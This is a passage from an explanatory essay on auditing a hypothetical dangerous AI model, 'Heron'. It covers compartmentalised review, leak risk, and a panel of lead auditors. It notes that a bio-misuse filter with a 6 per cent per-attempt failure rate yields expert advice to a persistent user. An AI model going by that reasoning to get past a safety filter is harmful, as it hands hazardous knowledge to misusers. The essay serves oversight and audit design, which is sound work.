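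Each group could reasonably approve what it has read. But if every attempt has an independent 6 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting expert advice at least once. Only a person who knows the success rate, that users can keep trying, and that the advice is expert can see that the release is dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor judges the whole system from only a part of it. They accept that a company may divide sensitive work among auditors, but want one lead auditor to combine the findings and take responsibility for the conclusion. They also want the lead auditor to see the results if another firm has tested the developer's security. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, citing research in which a signature requirement improved the results of financial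 audits. That research measured the quality of audits in another field, not the secrecy of the material.

A fully informed reviewer adds a small risk. If one more person reads all three of Heron's annexes, with the same 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance that all three leak rises from 0.09 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. With a panel of three such reviewers, it is about 3 per cent. Both figures are far below the 45 per cent for sixty full readers. If the annexes also share the vulnerable server, one full reader raises the chance from about 5 to 6 per cent. Calder would reduce the risk much more by moving the annexes to separate servers than by excluding that reader.

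For a model as dangerous as Heron, a panel is probably worth the extra risk. A single reviewer might misunderstand the biology, be on holiday or give in to pressure from a manager. A panel of three could include a biologist, a security specialist and someone who knows how customers will use the product. They could read the annexes together in a reading room and take no copies away, which would remove some of the ways the annexes could leak.

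Calder could also ask the readers of each annex to write down, without hazardous detail, what their approval depends on. The biologists might write that Heron is acceptable only if the filter holds against repeated attempts. Calder could show that sentence to the other two groups without revealing any virology answers, and the readers of the filter annex would know at once that the filter does not meet this condition. This works only for assumptions that people think to write down, so Calder would still need the panel.

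Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI to summarize or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. A model could read all three annexes and alert the panel to contradictions. It might miss some or invent others, since the AI agents that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI sometimes produced wrong or overconfident work. It would also need access to every annex, so Calder would have to protect the model's account at least as carefully as the human panel members' accounts.
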